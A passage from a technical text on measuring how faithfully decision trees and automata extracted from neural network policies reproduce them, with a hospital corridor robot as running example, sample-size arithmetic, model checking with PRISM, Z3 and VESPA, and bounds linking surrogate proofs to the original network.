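A high overall share is compatible with complete failure on the rule. Suppose the hospital records 10,000 states while the network drives the robot. With a person within two metres, the network pulls over if the load is ordinary and drives on if it is urgent. The extracted tree never tests the load, so it pulls over in both cases:

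| States | Number | Network | Tree | Same action | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody within two metres | 9,750 | drives on | drives on | 9,750 | 100% |
| Person ahead, ordinary load | 150 | pulls over | pulls over | 150 | 100% |
| Person ahead, urgent load | 100 | drives on | pulls over | 0 | 0% |
| *All with a person ahead* | 250 | | | 150 | 60% |
| *All states* | 10,000 | | | 9,900 | 99% |

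The tree always gives way, so it would pass a check of the rule. But the network drives at people whenever its load is urgent. CART could produce such a tree because adding the missing test for urgency would lower the Gini index of the whole record by only 0.012.

Overall agreement is the average of the agreement in each group, weighted by the group's share of the sample, so a small group hardly affects it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured this effect by taking a network that classifies points and fitting simple models to its predictions in the neighbourhoods of 50 chosen points. The mean squared difference between the simple models' probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of each point, but 0.109 close to the point.

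It also helps to compare the surrogate with a trivial policy. A robot that always drives on would agree with the network in 9,850 of the 10,000 states, or 98.5%, so the tree's 99% is not much of an achievement. Burger's *skill* score expresses this comparison:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement) / (trivial policy's disagreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than the trivial policy's. The tree scores 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem in networks that predict quantities. Some surrogates reproduced a network's output closely but missed the network's improvements over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

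If the network is stochastic, comparing only the most likely actions can miss large differences between it and the tree. Suppose the network pulls over with probability 0.6 and drives on with probability 0.4, while the tree always pulls over. Their most likely actions are the same, yet the network drives at people 40% of the time. The *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, is 0.4 here. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports a milder case with language models trained to imitate another model. One student matched the teacher's most likely next word or word fragment 94.25% of the time. Another matched it slightly less often, 93.82% of the time, but its probabilities were closer to the teacher's overall.

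When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the tree's output matches the network's exactly too rarely for a count of matches to be useful. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore reports the mean squared error between the network's torque and the tree's, along with the tree's success rate and return.

### What a disagreement costs

Another measure adds up the expected reward lost through disagreements rather than counting them, using the equation behind VIPER's bound. Each of the surrogate's actions loses V(s) − Q(s, surrogate's action), assuming the network chooses all later actions. The sum of these losses is the expected reward the surrogate loses relative to the network.

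Bastani and colleagues constructed an MDP in which counting a surrogate's mistakes and weighting them by the reward they lose lead to opposite conclusions. The states lie in a line, and the agent starts in the middle. In a version with 300 time steps, the agent can walk 98 steps left and then choose "down" to collect 300 points. If it takes another step left instead, it reaches a dead end worth nothing. The right-hand end, 99 steps from the start, is worth 299.5 points. Collecting either prize ends the episode.

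The network walks left, goes down and collects 300 points. It would also turn back from any state on the right except the last, because it would still have time to reach the larger prize. Now compare two very simple surrogates:

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Same action as the network | 99 | 1 |
| Total cost of disagreements | 300 | 0.5 |
| Reward earned | 0 | 299.5 |

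"Always left" disagrees with the network only once, in the state where it should go down, but that disagreement leaves it with no points. "Always right" disagrees 99 times. The first 98 disagreements lose no points, because switching to the network afterwards would still collect the full 300. The last one reduces the score from 300 to 299.5. On a longer line, "always left" would still score nothing, even though its agreement rate would be closer to 100%.

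Each disagreement must be weighted by the points lost by taking the action the surrogate chose, not the worst action, which VIPER uses for its resampling weights. In this MDP, choosing an unavailable action ends the episode, so the worst action loses 300 points in every state where either surrogate disagrees with the network. Weighted by the worst action, the disagreements of "always right" would total 99 × 300 = 29,700 points and those of "always left" 300, so "always left" would again score better, although it is the worse policy.

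Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses a reversed version of this measure to evaluate lists of rules extracted from networks. For each state the network visits, Garrido-Merchán calculates how much the network's action would gain or lose if the surrogate chose all later actions, then adds up the absolute values so that gains in some states can't cancel losses in others. In a puzzle with a key and a locked door, the resulting limit on the difference in return was typically about 13,700 times tighter than a worst-case limit based on the disagreement rate alone.

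Both measures depend on the reward, so a disagreement about giving way can register as no loss, as it would in the corridor with a penalty of 5. To assess the rule, the hospital should measure how much such disagreements increase the probability of blocking someone.

### Returns and whole episodes

The difference in return is the network's average total reward minus the surrogate's. It is easy to measure, but policies that behave differently can earn the same reward. In pole balancing, the VIPER tree and the mixtures that Vasić and colleagues compared all earned the maximum score of 200, although the mixtures followed the network more closely. Bastani and colleagues' tree for toy Pong played perfectly in test runs but loses from some starting positions. Garrido-Merchán's rule lists followed the network closely in pole balancing but earned less than trees from CART and VIPER.

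Another measure is the share of episodes in which the two policies never disagree. One policy controls the episode, and at each step the tester also computes the action the other would take. If both policies are deterministic, it makes no difference which one is in control, because they produce the same episode until they disagree. The share of episodes with a disagreement also limits how much the two policies' probabilities of breaking a rule can differ.

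The share of episodes without disagreements can't be calculated from the agreement per step alone. The 10,000 corridor states might come from 500 episodes of 20 steps. If the 100 disagreements fell in 100 different episodes, 80% of episodes would have none, but if they filled five episodes completely, 99% would have none. This measure can be too strict for long episodes, since a single harmless disagreement makes the whole episode count as a failure. With 97.9% agreement per step and independent disagreements, only about 1.4% of 200-step episodes would have no disagreements.

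### Agreement on input sequences

To test a controller with memory, the tester must give it and the network the same sequences and count how often their outputs match. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) did this in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples* for networks that accept or reject strings of symbols, using 1,000 random strings at each of four lengths from 10 to 1,000. For one group of ten networks, average agreement was 92% on strings of length 10 and 88% on longer ones.

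An incomplete controller can't process every sequence, so its fidelity figure needs a second figure for the share of sequences it can process. An older extraction method in the same study produced automata with about 65,000 states on average for one group of networks. These automata agreed with the networks on every training string they could process, but they could process only 12% of the training strings.

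Random sequences can also miss a large difference between the surrogate and the network. Weiss and her co-authors trained a network to recognise strings of letters and balanced parentheses. They then extracted an automaton with L*, using random strings to search for disagreements between the automaton and the network. The search found only two in 400 seconds, both within the first minute. Yet the resulting automaton disagreed with the network on about 13% of the training strings. Many of those contained nested parentheses, which random strings rarely do. A search guided by the network's hidden states led to an automaton that agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. It also found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

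### Whose states?

It is natural to compare the surrogate with the network on states the network visits when measuring how well the surrogate describes it in normal use. However, Garrido-Merchán points out that states the network almost never visits barely affect the resulting disagreement rate, no matter how much the two policies differ there.

The model checker explores the states that the surrogate reaches, so agreement in those states matters too. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) measures it by running each candidate program and comparing its choices with the trained network's in the states the program reaches. In the corridor, the tree waits at the wall when the network would drive past. If each wait lasts three steps and driving past takes one, the 100 disagreements become 300, and agreement falls to 9,900 out of 10,200 states,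 or 97%.

The most informative states for an ethical rule are those where the rule applies. The hospital can pick them out of its recordings or create them in a simulator, provided they could really occur. Burger generated test inputs by adding random noise to census records, and about 73% had physically impossible values, such as a negative capital gain or a working week of more than 168 hours. Preserving the correlations between features did not change this share.

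The corridor robot has only twelve possible observations, so the hospital can test them all. The tree and the network differ on two of them, when a person is one or two metres ahead and the load is urgent, so they agree on 83%. The same tree and network therefore agree on 99%, 97%, 83% or 60% of states, depending on how the hospital chooses the states. Testing every state also produces a complete list of disagreements and needs no statistics. Garrido-Merchán tested all 16,944 reachable states of the key-and-door puzzle, but testing every state is impossible for most robots with cameras.

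### How many samples a claim needs

If the true disagreement rate is p, the probability of finding no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean test at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

With no disagreements in 300 samples, the hospital can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If there are none in 3,000 samples, the limit falls to about 0.1%. With one disagreement in n samples, the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

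Here n must count only the samples in which the rule applies. To show that the tree and the network disagree in fewer than 0.1% of states with a person ahead, the hospital needs 3,000 such states. These states make up only 2.5% of its recordings, so the hospital would have to record about 120,000 states or place people in front of the robot in a simulator.

The same reasoning applies when L* replaces its equivalence query with random tests. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) describes the resulting claim as "probably approximately correct": with a chosen confidence, the controller is wrong on at most a share ε of sequences from the distribution used for testing. L* may propose many controllers, and each test is another opportunity for a bad one to pass by luck. According to *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023), the k-th test therefore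 needs at least

(1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

sequences, where d is the permitted chance of error over all the tests together. For ε = 1% and d = 5%, this is 369 sequences for the first test and 993 for the tenth. A hospital that extracts 80 trees and keeps the one with the highest agreement has a similar problem, and should test the chosen tree again on new states.

The steps of one episode are not independent samples. If a person stands in front of the robot for 15 steps, the recording contains 15 almost identical states, and the two policies will probably agree on all of them or on none. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had to deal with a similar dependence between repeated audits of the same model. They replaced n with the effective sample size

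n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the hospital has 3,000 states from 150 episodes, 20 from each. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 286 independent samples, and the limit on the disagreement rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

If the test finds no disagreements, the data cannot be used to estimate ρ. The cautious solution is to count episodes instead of states. With 150 independent episodes and no disagreements, the hospital can claim that fewer than 2% of episodes contain a disagreement.

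### What to report

Farooq and Iqbal report where their trees and networks disagree, which is more useful than the overall figure alone: 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded states and only 7% close to another drone. They think this explains why the trees' collision probabilities matched the networks' so well. But they don't report how often drones are close to each other. The trees and networks disagree in 2.1% of states, so disagreements close to another drone make up about 0.15% of all states. If drones are that close in 10% of states, agreement there is about 98.5%, but if they are that close in only 1%, it is about 85%.

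For each rule, a report should therefore state how many tested states the rule applies to and in how many of those the two policies agree. It should also describe how the states were collected: which policy controlled the robot, how the episodes started, how many there were, and whether a simulator placed people in the robot's way.

Finally, it should list the disagreements found, with the observation and both actions, because the consequences depend on which action each one chose. If the tree pulls over where the network drives on, as in all 100 disagreements in the corridor, a proof about the tree can hide a fault in the network. If the tree drives on where the network pulls over, the model checker may report a fault that the network doesn't have. That wastes time, but the hospital can discover the mistake by running the network in the same situation.

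The hospital can also test whether its extraction method preserves faults. Liu and Yang planted one known flaw in each of 24 copies of clinical prediction models, and a language model that could only query the copies found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Similarly, the hospital could train a copy of its network to drive at people in staff uniforms, then extract a tree from the copy. If the tree gives way to everyone, the method could miss a similar fault in the original network.

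## Model-checking the surrogate and using its counterexamples

A model checker tests the surrogate together with a model of its environment, so the result concerns both. Checking decisions one at a time isn't enough. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because its errors add up over a long run.

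### The model of the environment

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the ball and paddles move in the Atari game Pong, so they couldn't try to prove that their 769-node tree never loses. They could only examine single decisions by calculating how far the observed numbers would have to change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than 2.9 seconds for each of five random game states. For a neural network with the same kind of input, Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. In the corridor, this kind of check could show that the robot pulls over whenever it observes a person within two metres, but not that two metres is far enough.

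When a policy is checked against a model, errors in the model carry over to the result. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had 716 kinds of patient condition, with probabilities estimated from about 17,000 patients treated between 2001 and 2012. In the model, 87.5% of patients survive under the policy, the highest rate any policy can achieve. The figure is exact for the model, but Gross warns that it may not carry over to real hospitals, partly because standards of care may have changed. The policy also relied mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, and much less on the patient's condition. This doesn't reduce survival in the model, but it could harm patients whom the model represents badly.

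### Building the Markov chain

When the corridor has finitely many states, a program can combine it with the surrogate as follows:

1. Start with the corridor's initial state and, for a controller, its initial memory state.
2. Give the surrogate the observation for that state and look up its action.
3. Add every state that can follow this action, with its probability from the MDP.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no new ones appear.

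For a controller with memory, each state of the chain is a pair of a corridor state s and a memory state n. In the notation of the section on controllers, the probability of moving from one pair to another is

P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · P(s, a, s′) · η(n′ | n, z)

where z is the robot's observation in state s. For a tree, one can leave out n and η.

The program adds only states that the robot can reach under this policy, and these may be a small part of the MDP. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies a tool of the same name to a maintenance policy for three bridges that share a budget. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain for checking whether any bridge fails within 20 years had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds. The tool queried a neural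 network policy in each state, but the construction is the same for a tree. The tool accepts only policies without memory.

The probability that a bridge fails under the policy was 3.55%. Gross also checked the full MDP and found that the best possible policy would reduce this risk to zero, so all of the risk comes from the policy. In the sepsis model, by contrast, 12.5% of patients die even under the best policy. The hospital should also calculate the lowest probability of blocking someone that any policy could achieve. If that is above 1%, no policy can meet the limit, and the hospital has to change the corridor, the robot's hardware or the rule. Gross made up some of the deterioration rates for the bridges, so the 3.55% illustrates the method but is weak evidence about real bridges.

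### Fifty steps in the corridor

Suppose a trip lasts 50 steps. At each step, a person is ahead with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps, and the surrogate wrongly drives on in 2% of those cases. A deterministic tree would have this error rate if it mishandled one kind of situation that made up 2% of encounters. The probability of blocking someone at each step is then 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002.

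The chain needs only three states: "nobody ahead", "gave way" and "blocked". From either of the unblocked states, the next state is "nobody ahead" with probability 0.9, "gave way" with 0.098 and "blocked" with 0.002. The robot can't undo a breach, so "blocked" leads only to itself. Let vₖ be the probability of a breach within k steps. Then

v₀ = 0
vₖ = 0.002 + 0.998 · vₖ₋₁

This gives 0.002 after one step and 0.003996 after two. In general vₖ = 1 − 0.998ᵏ, so after 50 steps the probability is about 9.5%. A surrogate that treats 98% of people correctly therefore fails the rule P≤0.01 [ F≤50 blocked ] by a wide margin.

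To meet the 1% limit, the error rate e must satisfy 1 − (1 − 0.1e)⁵⁰ ≤ 0.01, which requires e to be about 0.2% or less. This is one error in 500 encounters, a tenth of the original rate. Showing this with tests alone would take about 1,500 independent encounters without an error, by the rule for clean tests in the previous section.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions about people, even when the surrogate still treats 2% of them wrongly. If someone is ahead with probability 0.3, perhaps during visiting hours, the surrogate has a 26% chance of blocking someone. If people are still ahead 10% of the time, but each stays for five steps and the tree gives way either for all five steps or for none of them, the robot meets one person per trip on average and has at most a 2% chance of blocking someone.

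If the hospital doesn't know how busy the corridor is, it can specify a range and ask for the worst case. With a range from 0.05 to 0.3, the worst case would be 26%, and that bound would hold for any value in the range, even one that changed from step to step. The drawback is that a surrogate may fail the check because of crowds that rarely occur.

A failed check also has to help the hospital find the fault. For a rule such as "never blocked", one bad run is a complete counterexample. For a probability limit, the counterexample is usually a set of runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. In the original example, the runs in which the robot blocks someone within the first six steps have a total probability of 1.2%, so they are enough to refute the 1% limit. The hospital can group these runs by the tree leaf that produced the last action. If nearly all of them end at the leaf for urgent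 loads, the hospital needs to examine that leaf.

Changing the policy or its observations and checking again can also reveal faults. Gross altered the bridge policy's observations so that the plan always appeared to be in its last four years, and the probability of a failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. The policy loses no reward if the bridge fails after year 20, so it had apparently learned to economise on maintenance towards the end. A delivery robot trained in fixed-length episodes could acquire a similar habit, and the hospital could test for it in the same way.

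### Distances as unknowns for a solver

The chain works only if the program can list the states one by one. If distances are real numbers, there are infinitely many states, but a solver can treat the distances as unknowns.

Suppose a person is standing still between three and five metres ahead, the load is ordinary, and the robot covers 1.2 metres per step. The tree pulls over if the person is within two metres. The robot has blocked the person if it comes within one metre without being at the wall. Write d₀, d₁ and d₂ for the distances at the start and after one and two steps. The robot blocks the person on the second step if there are numbers that satisfy

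3 ≤ d₀ ≤ 5
d₀ > 2 and d₁ = d₀ − 1.2
d₁ > 2 and d₂ = d₁ − 1.2
d₂ ≤ 1

Z3, a widely used solver for logical conditions that involve arithmetic, can find such numbers or prove that none exist. Here it might return d₀ = 3.3. After one step the person is 2.1 metres away, just outside the tree's threshold, so the robot drives on and ends up 0.9 metres from the person. If no numbers satisfied the constraints, that would prove that the robot never blocks anyone on its second step from any starting distance in the range.

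Raising the threshold to 2.2 metres removes the fault, because the robot then drives on only when it is more than 2.2 metres from the person, and after that step it is still more than one metre away. The same argument applies at every step, so it proves the rule for a trip of any length, as long as the person stands still.

Without such an argument, the constraints need another copy of the tree and the environment for each further step. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so over 40 steps there are up to 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, sequences of leaves. Most are impossible, and a good solver discards large groups of them at once, but the work can still grow quickly. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a compromise in which the solver handles a few steps, encloses all the resulting states in a rectangle, and starts again from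 that rectangle. This is often more tractable, but each rectangle may contain states the system can't reach, and these errors accumulate.

### The first proofs about extracted trees

Bastani and colleagues used Z3 in this way in 2018. Their toy version of Pong has one paddle, at the bottom of the screen, and a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes from a neural network, and both the tree and the network played perfectly in tests.

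To prove that the tree never loses, they tried to show that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down and come back. Since the claim would apply again each time the ball returned, proving it would show that the ball never gets past the paddle.

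The claim was false. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, although Bastani and his co-authors note that they couldn't rule out other failures in it. They found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action where the tree had chosen badly, and the other lengthens the paddle from eight units to nine. They ran the verifier again after each repair and proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

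Lengthening the paddle changes the environment and leaves the policy as it is. The hospital could similarly limit the corridor robot to one metre per step, which would make the original threshold of two metres sufficient. For an ethical rule, such a repair may be better than adding tests to the tree, because it gives every policy more room for error.

Their other proof was about a version of cart-pole in which the cart must also move right. A tree with a single test and two leaves earned the maximum reward. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first 10 steps of a 200-step episode. The proof also replaced the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is close while the pole is nearly upright. The proof doesn't bound the approximation error, so strictly it applies only to the simplified model. Vasić and colleagues' mixtures of trees passed the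 same 10-step check with the same approximation.

A perfect reward also did not guarantee a stricter property. Bastani and colleagues also wanted a *stable* controller, one that always returns the pole to upright after a small push. Neither the tree nor the network it imitated was stable, because the reward requires only that the pole doesn't fall. They obtained a stable tree by having it imitate a conventional controller designed for stability instead.

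### Pushing boxes through the leaves

Another method tracks whole ranges of states at once. In *VESPA*, König and colleagues represent the possible states as boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Each leaf of an ordinary tree also covers a box-shaped region, so the tree divides any box of states into smaller boxes, each with a single action.

In the corridor example, the first box contains all distances from 3 to 5 metres. The robot drives on throughout this range, so the next box runs from 1.8 to 3.8. The tree's threshold splits this box at 2. The robot pulls over below 2 and drives on above it, and driving on leads to distances between 0.8 and 2.6. Part of this last box lies within one metre of the person, so the check fails on the second step, as it did with the solver.

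The boxes are exact when there is only one variable, but with several they can include combinations of values that never occur. Suppose the robot slows down as it approaches people, moving at 1.5 metres per step when it is three metres away and 0.5 when it is one metre away. A box that covers both cases allows any distance from one to three metres together with any speed from 0.5 to 1.5. It therefore includes a robot moving at 1.5 metres per step from one metre away, so the verifier may report a breach that can't happen.

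König and colleagues can also use *zonotopes*, symmetric shapes with slanted sides, which preserve such links between variables if the movement follows linear equations. But a tree cuts a zonotope into pieces that are usually not zonotopes, so the verifier has to enclose each piece in a slightly larger zonotope. König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole, where the tree switches actions often, and zonotopes for a task in which position and velocity are closely linked.

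The method assumes that each action has only one possible result in a given state. People are less predictable, so a model of the corridor would have to include every movement they might make. The check would then establish whether the robot can ever block anyone, but not how likely that is. If a visitor can step out of a side room directly in front of the robot, no policy would pass. The hospital would have to exclude such cases from the rule or return to a model with probabilities.

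### Grouping states by what is true in them

*Predicate abstraction* groups states according to whether certain statements hold, such as "a person is within two metres" or "the robot is at the wall". Each combination of true and false statements forms one abstract state. An arrow runs from one abstract state to another if the policy can lead from at least one concrete state in the first to one in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the start to a breach, the policy is safe for any number of steps. A path to a breach may be *spurious*, because the concrete state that one arrow reaches may differ from the one where the next arrow begins. For example, a robot that always starts exactly five metres away reaches 3.8, 2.6 and 1.4 metres, and never blocks anyone. But with only the two-metre statement, the abstraction contains an arrow from "beyond two metres" to a breach, because a robot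 at 2.1 metres would cause one. The method then adds statements that divide the distances more finely and repeats the check.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, applied this to *tree ensembles*, in which many trees each score every action and the policy takes the one with the highest total. They used Veritas, a solver built for such ensembles, to decide where the arrows go. It was at least ten times as fast as Z3 and another general solver on all but the smallest problems. They trained the ensembles to imitate neural networks on planning puzzles, an aircraft-parts logistics task and a small wheeled robot. Most of the ensembles were much faster to verify than their networks, and for some the proof took seconds while the check of the network was still unfinished after 12 hours. One of the robot networks drives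 into a wall, but the ensembles that imitate it turn away at the last step and are safe. Jain and her co-authors call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged it.

### What "unsafe" means

Boxes, zonotopes and abstract states can all include more than the robot can reach. If this larger set contains no breach, the real robot can't cause one, provided the environment model is right, so a "safe" result is a proof. An "unsafe" result means only that the larger set contains a breach, which the real robot may or may not be able to cause.

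The simplest way to check whether a suspected failure is real is to simulate the policy from starting points in the suspicious region. König and colleagues did this for mountain-car, a task where a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. For 2,737 small starting regions, the verifier had failed to prove that the car always arrives in time. Simulations found a real failure in 2,698 of them (98.6%), so at most 39 were false alarms.

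False alarms were more common in cart-pole. After one step, a box was typically at most 0.02% wider than necessary, but a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf creates an extra piece with the wrong action, and these pieces accumulate over many steps. In 21 cases, the team divided the starting states behind the first reported breach into 16 smaller boxes and checked each one separately. In 16 of these cases, none of the smaller boxes produced a breach at the reported step, so the original alarm at that step was false.

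The hospital should therefore record each result as proved safe, shown to fail by a concrete run, or undecided. Resolving an undecided result may require smaller boxes or more memory, and such a result doesn't justify rejecting a robot.

### High returns and rare failures

Results from the same verifier show that the earlier 10-step proofs establish little. König and colleagues selected three trees from VIPER and three that they had trained directly, all with nearly the maximum return in cart-pole. All six passed the 10-step check, but the verifier couldn't prove any of them safe for all 200 steps.

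The team found real failures in two of the VIPER trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a state. The team also checked all 21 trees it had extracted with VIPER, including weaker ones. It found real failures within 200 steps in 20 of them and couldn't prove the remaining one safe.

How much a rare failure matters depends on the rule. With 12 failures in 100 million starts, the tree would easily satisfy a rule that limits failures to 1% of starts, but it breaks a rule that allows none. The failures are also rare only if the robot's real starting states resemble the sampled ones. If a particular bed in the corridor always puts the robot in one of the bad positions, the failure could happen every day.

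### Retraining from the counterexamples

In Pong, Bastani and his co-authors studied the counterexample and repaired the tree by hand. VESPA automates the repair:

1. Follow the boxes step by step until one of them leaves the safe region.
2. Take the part outside the safe region and trace it back through the recorded actions, by ten steps in cart-pole.
3. Train the tree further by reinforcement learning, with half the episodes starting in the traced regions and half in the usual starting states.
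4. Verify the new tree. In cart-pole, keep it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before, and otherwise try again from the old tree.

Tracing back is necessary because it is too late to act by the time of the breach. In the corridor example, the robot ends up between 0.8 and 1 metre from the person. One step earlier it was between 2 and 2.2 metres away, and at the start between 3.2 and 3.4. Only 10% of ordinary episodes begin in that range, if all starting distances from 3 to 5 metres are equally likely. VESPA's mixture raises the share to 55%.

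For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same loop with all episodes starting in the usual states:

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain-car: runs that end with a proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
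| Mountain-car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

In cart-pole, counterexamples mainly saved time. Trees trained with them were proved safe for about 85 steps after two rounds of training, while trees trained without them took ten rounds to reach the same length. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, so the trees may be safe for longer than the figures show.

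In mountain-car, the property required the car to reach the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. Before the repair, the verifier could prove this for only 56% of the starting regions on average. Most runs ended with a complete proof whether or not they used counterexamples, so much of the improvement came from training longer and verifying each new tree. The advantage of 53 proofs over 46 is also uncertain, because the 60 runs started from only six policies.

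The lower return in cart-pole matters for a rule about giving way, because a repaired robot could obey the rule by simply staying at the wall. VESPA accepted a new cart-pole tree if the proof covered at least as many steps, however much return it lost. König and colleagues think the return probably fell because the extra training episodes ended after 200 steps, while the return counts up to 500. The hospital should accept a repaired tree only if it also passes the check that deliveries arrive. It should also repeat all the earlier checks, since a change that fixes one leaf can alter what happens elsewhere.

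König and colleagues repaired trees that were trained directly, not extracted from a network. If an extracted tree were repaired this way, it would no longer be a copy of its network. To improve the network, the hospital can train it on the situations in the counterexample and then extract a new surrogate, as Carr and colleagues do with recurrent networks.

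## What a verified surrogate says about the original network

A proof about the surrogate does not by itself prove anything about the network. The corridor tree that never tests the load gives way to everyone, so it passes a check of the rule, but the network it imitates drives at people whenever the load is urgent. A surrogate can also fail a check because of a fault the network doesn't have, as Bastani and colleagues' tree for toy Pong did. The hospital also needs to know how the two policies are related, most obviously how often they disagree.

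### From a disagreement rate to a breach probability

Suppose a trip lasts H steps and both policies are deterministic. Imagine two copies of the corridor, one with the tree in control and one with the network, in which chance events turn out the same way as long as the robots act the same way. The two copies stay identical until the policies first choose different actions. If the network's robot blocks someone and the tree's robot doesn't, the policies must have disagreed at some step. Therefore

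P(network breaks the rule) ≤ P(tree breaks the rule) + P(at least one disagreement in H steps)

The probability of at least one disagreement is no larger than the sum of the probabilities of a disagreement at each step. If ε is the average disagreement rate over the H steps, that sum is H·ε, which gives

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H·ε

The hospital has to measure ε on complete trips from the usual starting states, with either policy in control. For stochastic policies, ε is the average total variation distance instead of the disagreement rate. Swapping the policies in the same argument shows that p(network) is at least p(tree) − H·ε. So if the tree exceeds the limit by more than H·ε, the network also exceeds it.

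If each of N robots departs from its tree at rate ε, the chance that at least one does so at a given step is at most N·ε, so the extra term becomes N·H·ε.

These terms grow quickly. Even if the tree never blocks anyone, a 1% limit over 50 steps requires a disagreement rate of at most one in 5,000. Over 200 steps, the maximum rate falls to one in 20,000, and for a team of five robots over the same 200 steps, it falls to one in 100,000.

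The bound cannot be improved without more information about the disagreements. Suppose exactly one person appears in each 100-step run. The tree yields to them and the network doesn't, and both drive on in the other 99 steps. Fidelity is 99%, so H·ε = 100 × 0.01 = 1. The tree's breach probability is 0 and the network's is 1, which is the largest difference the bound allows. The version for teams can be tight too. If exactly one of ten robots meets a person in each run, each robot disagrees with its tree on 0.1% of steps, but the team blocks someone in every run.

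### The drone study in full

Farooq and Iqbal's study is a good test of how useful the bound is, because they checked the trees and then simulated the networks. In their main experiment, five drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three stationary targets for up to 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to drones within range. The reward is 10 points per target and 100 for finding all three, minus one point per collision.

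Trees that received only the drones' 14 raw observations agreed with the networks on 78.2% of held-out samples. Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 features. Those about positions and distances raised agreement to 89.4%, those about messages to 94.7%, and those about task progress to 97.9%. The finished trees used between 32 and 38 of the 50 features.

Translating the trees into PRISM's input language required whole numbers, so a test such as "distance at most 3.5" became "squared distance at most 12". The resulting model differs slightly from the tree. At each leaf, it takes the tree's action with a probability estimated from held-out data, 0.94 on average, and otherwise picks another action at random. A joint model of all five drones would have been too large, so the check covered each pair separately, using a statistical model estimated from 1,000 simulated runs in place of the other drones.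 The collision probabilities of the ten pairs were then added up. The whole check took 52 minutes.

The model met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five on safety. It found all the targets in time with probability 43.8%, below the required 50%, and the drones specialised in different roles with probability 68.8%, below the required 75%. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the networks themselves for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared six of the properties:

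| Property | Required | Tree model | Network | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | ≤ 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Boundary violation | ≤ 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Minimum separation kept | ≥ 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target found | ≥ 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets found | ≥ 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
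| Coordinated capture | ≥ 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

On all six, the network did slightly better than the tree model and fell on the same side of the limit.

The bound contributes nothing to this result. For 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, it is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, and a probability can never exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on the simulations. Their formula also leaves out the number of drones, which would raise the bound to 21. To guarantee a collision rate below 1% with this bound, the trees could disagree with the networks on at most seven decisions in a million, and a test on 20,000 samples cannot establish a rate that low.

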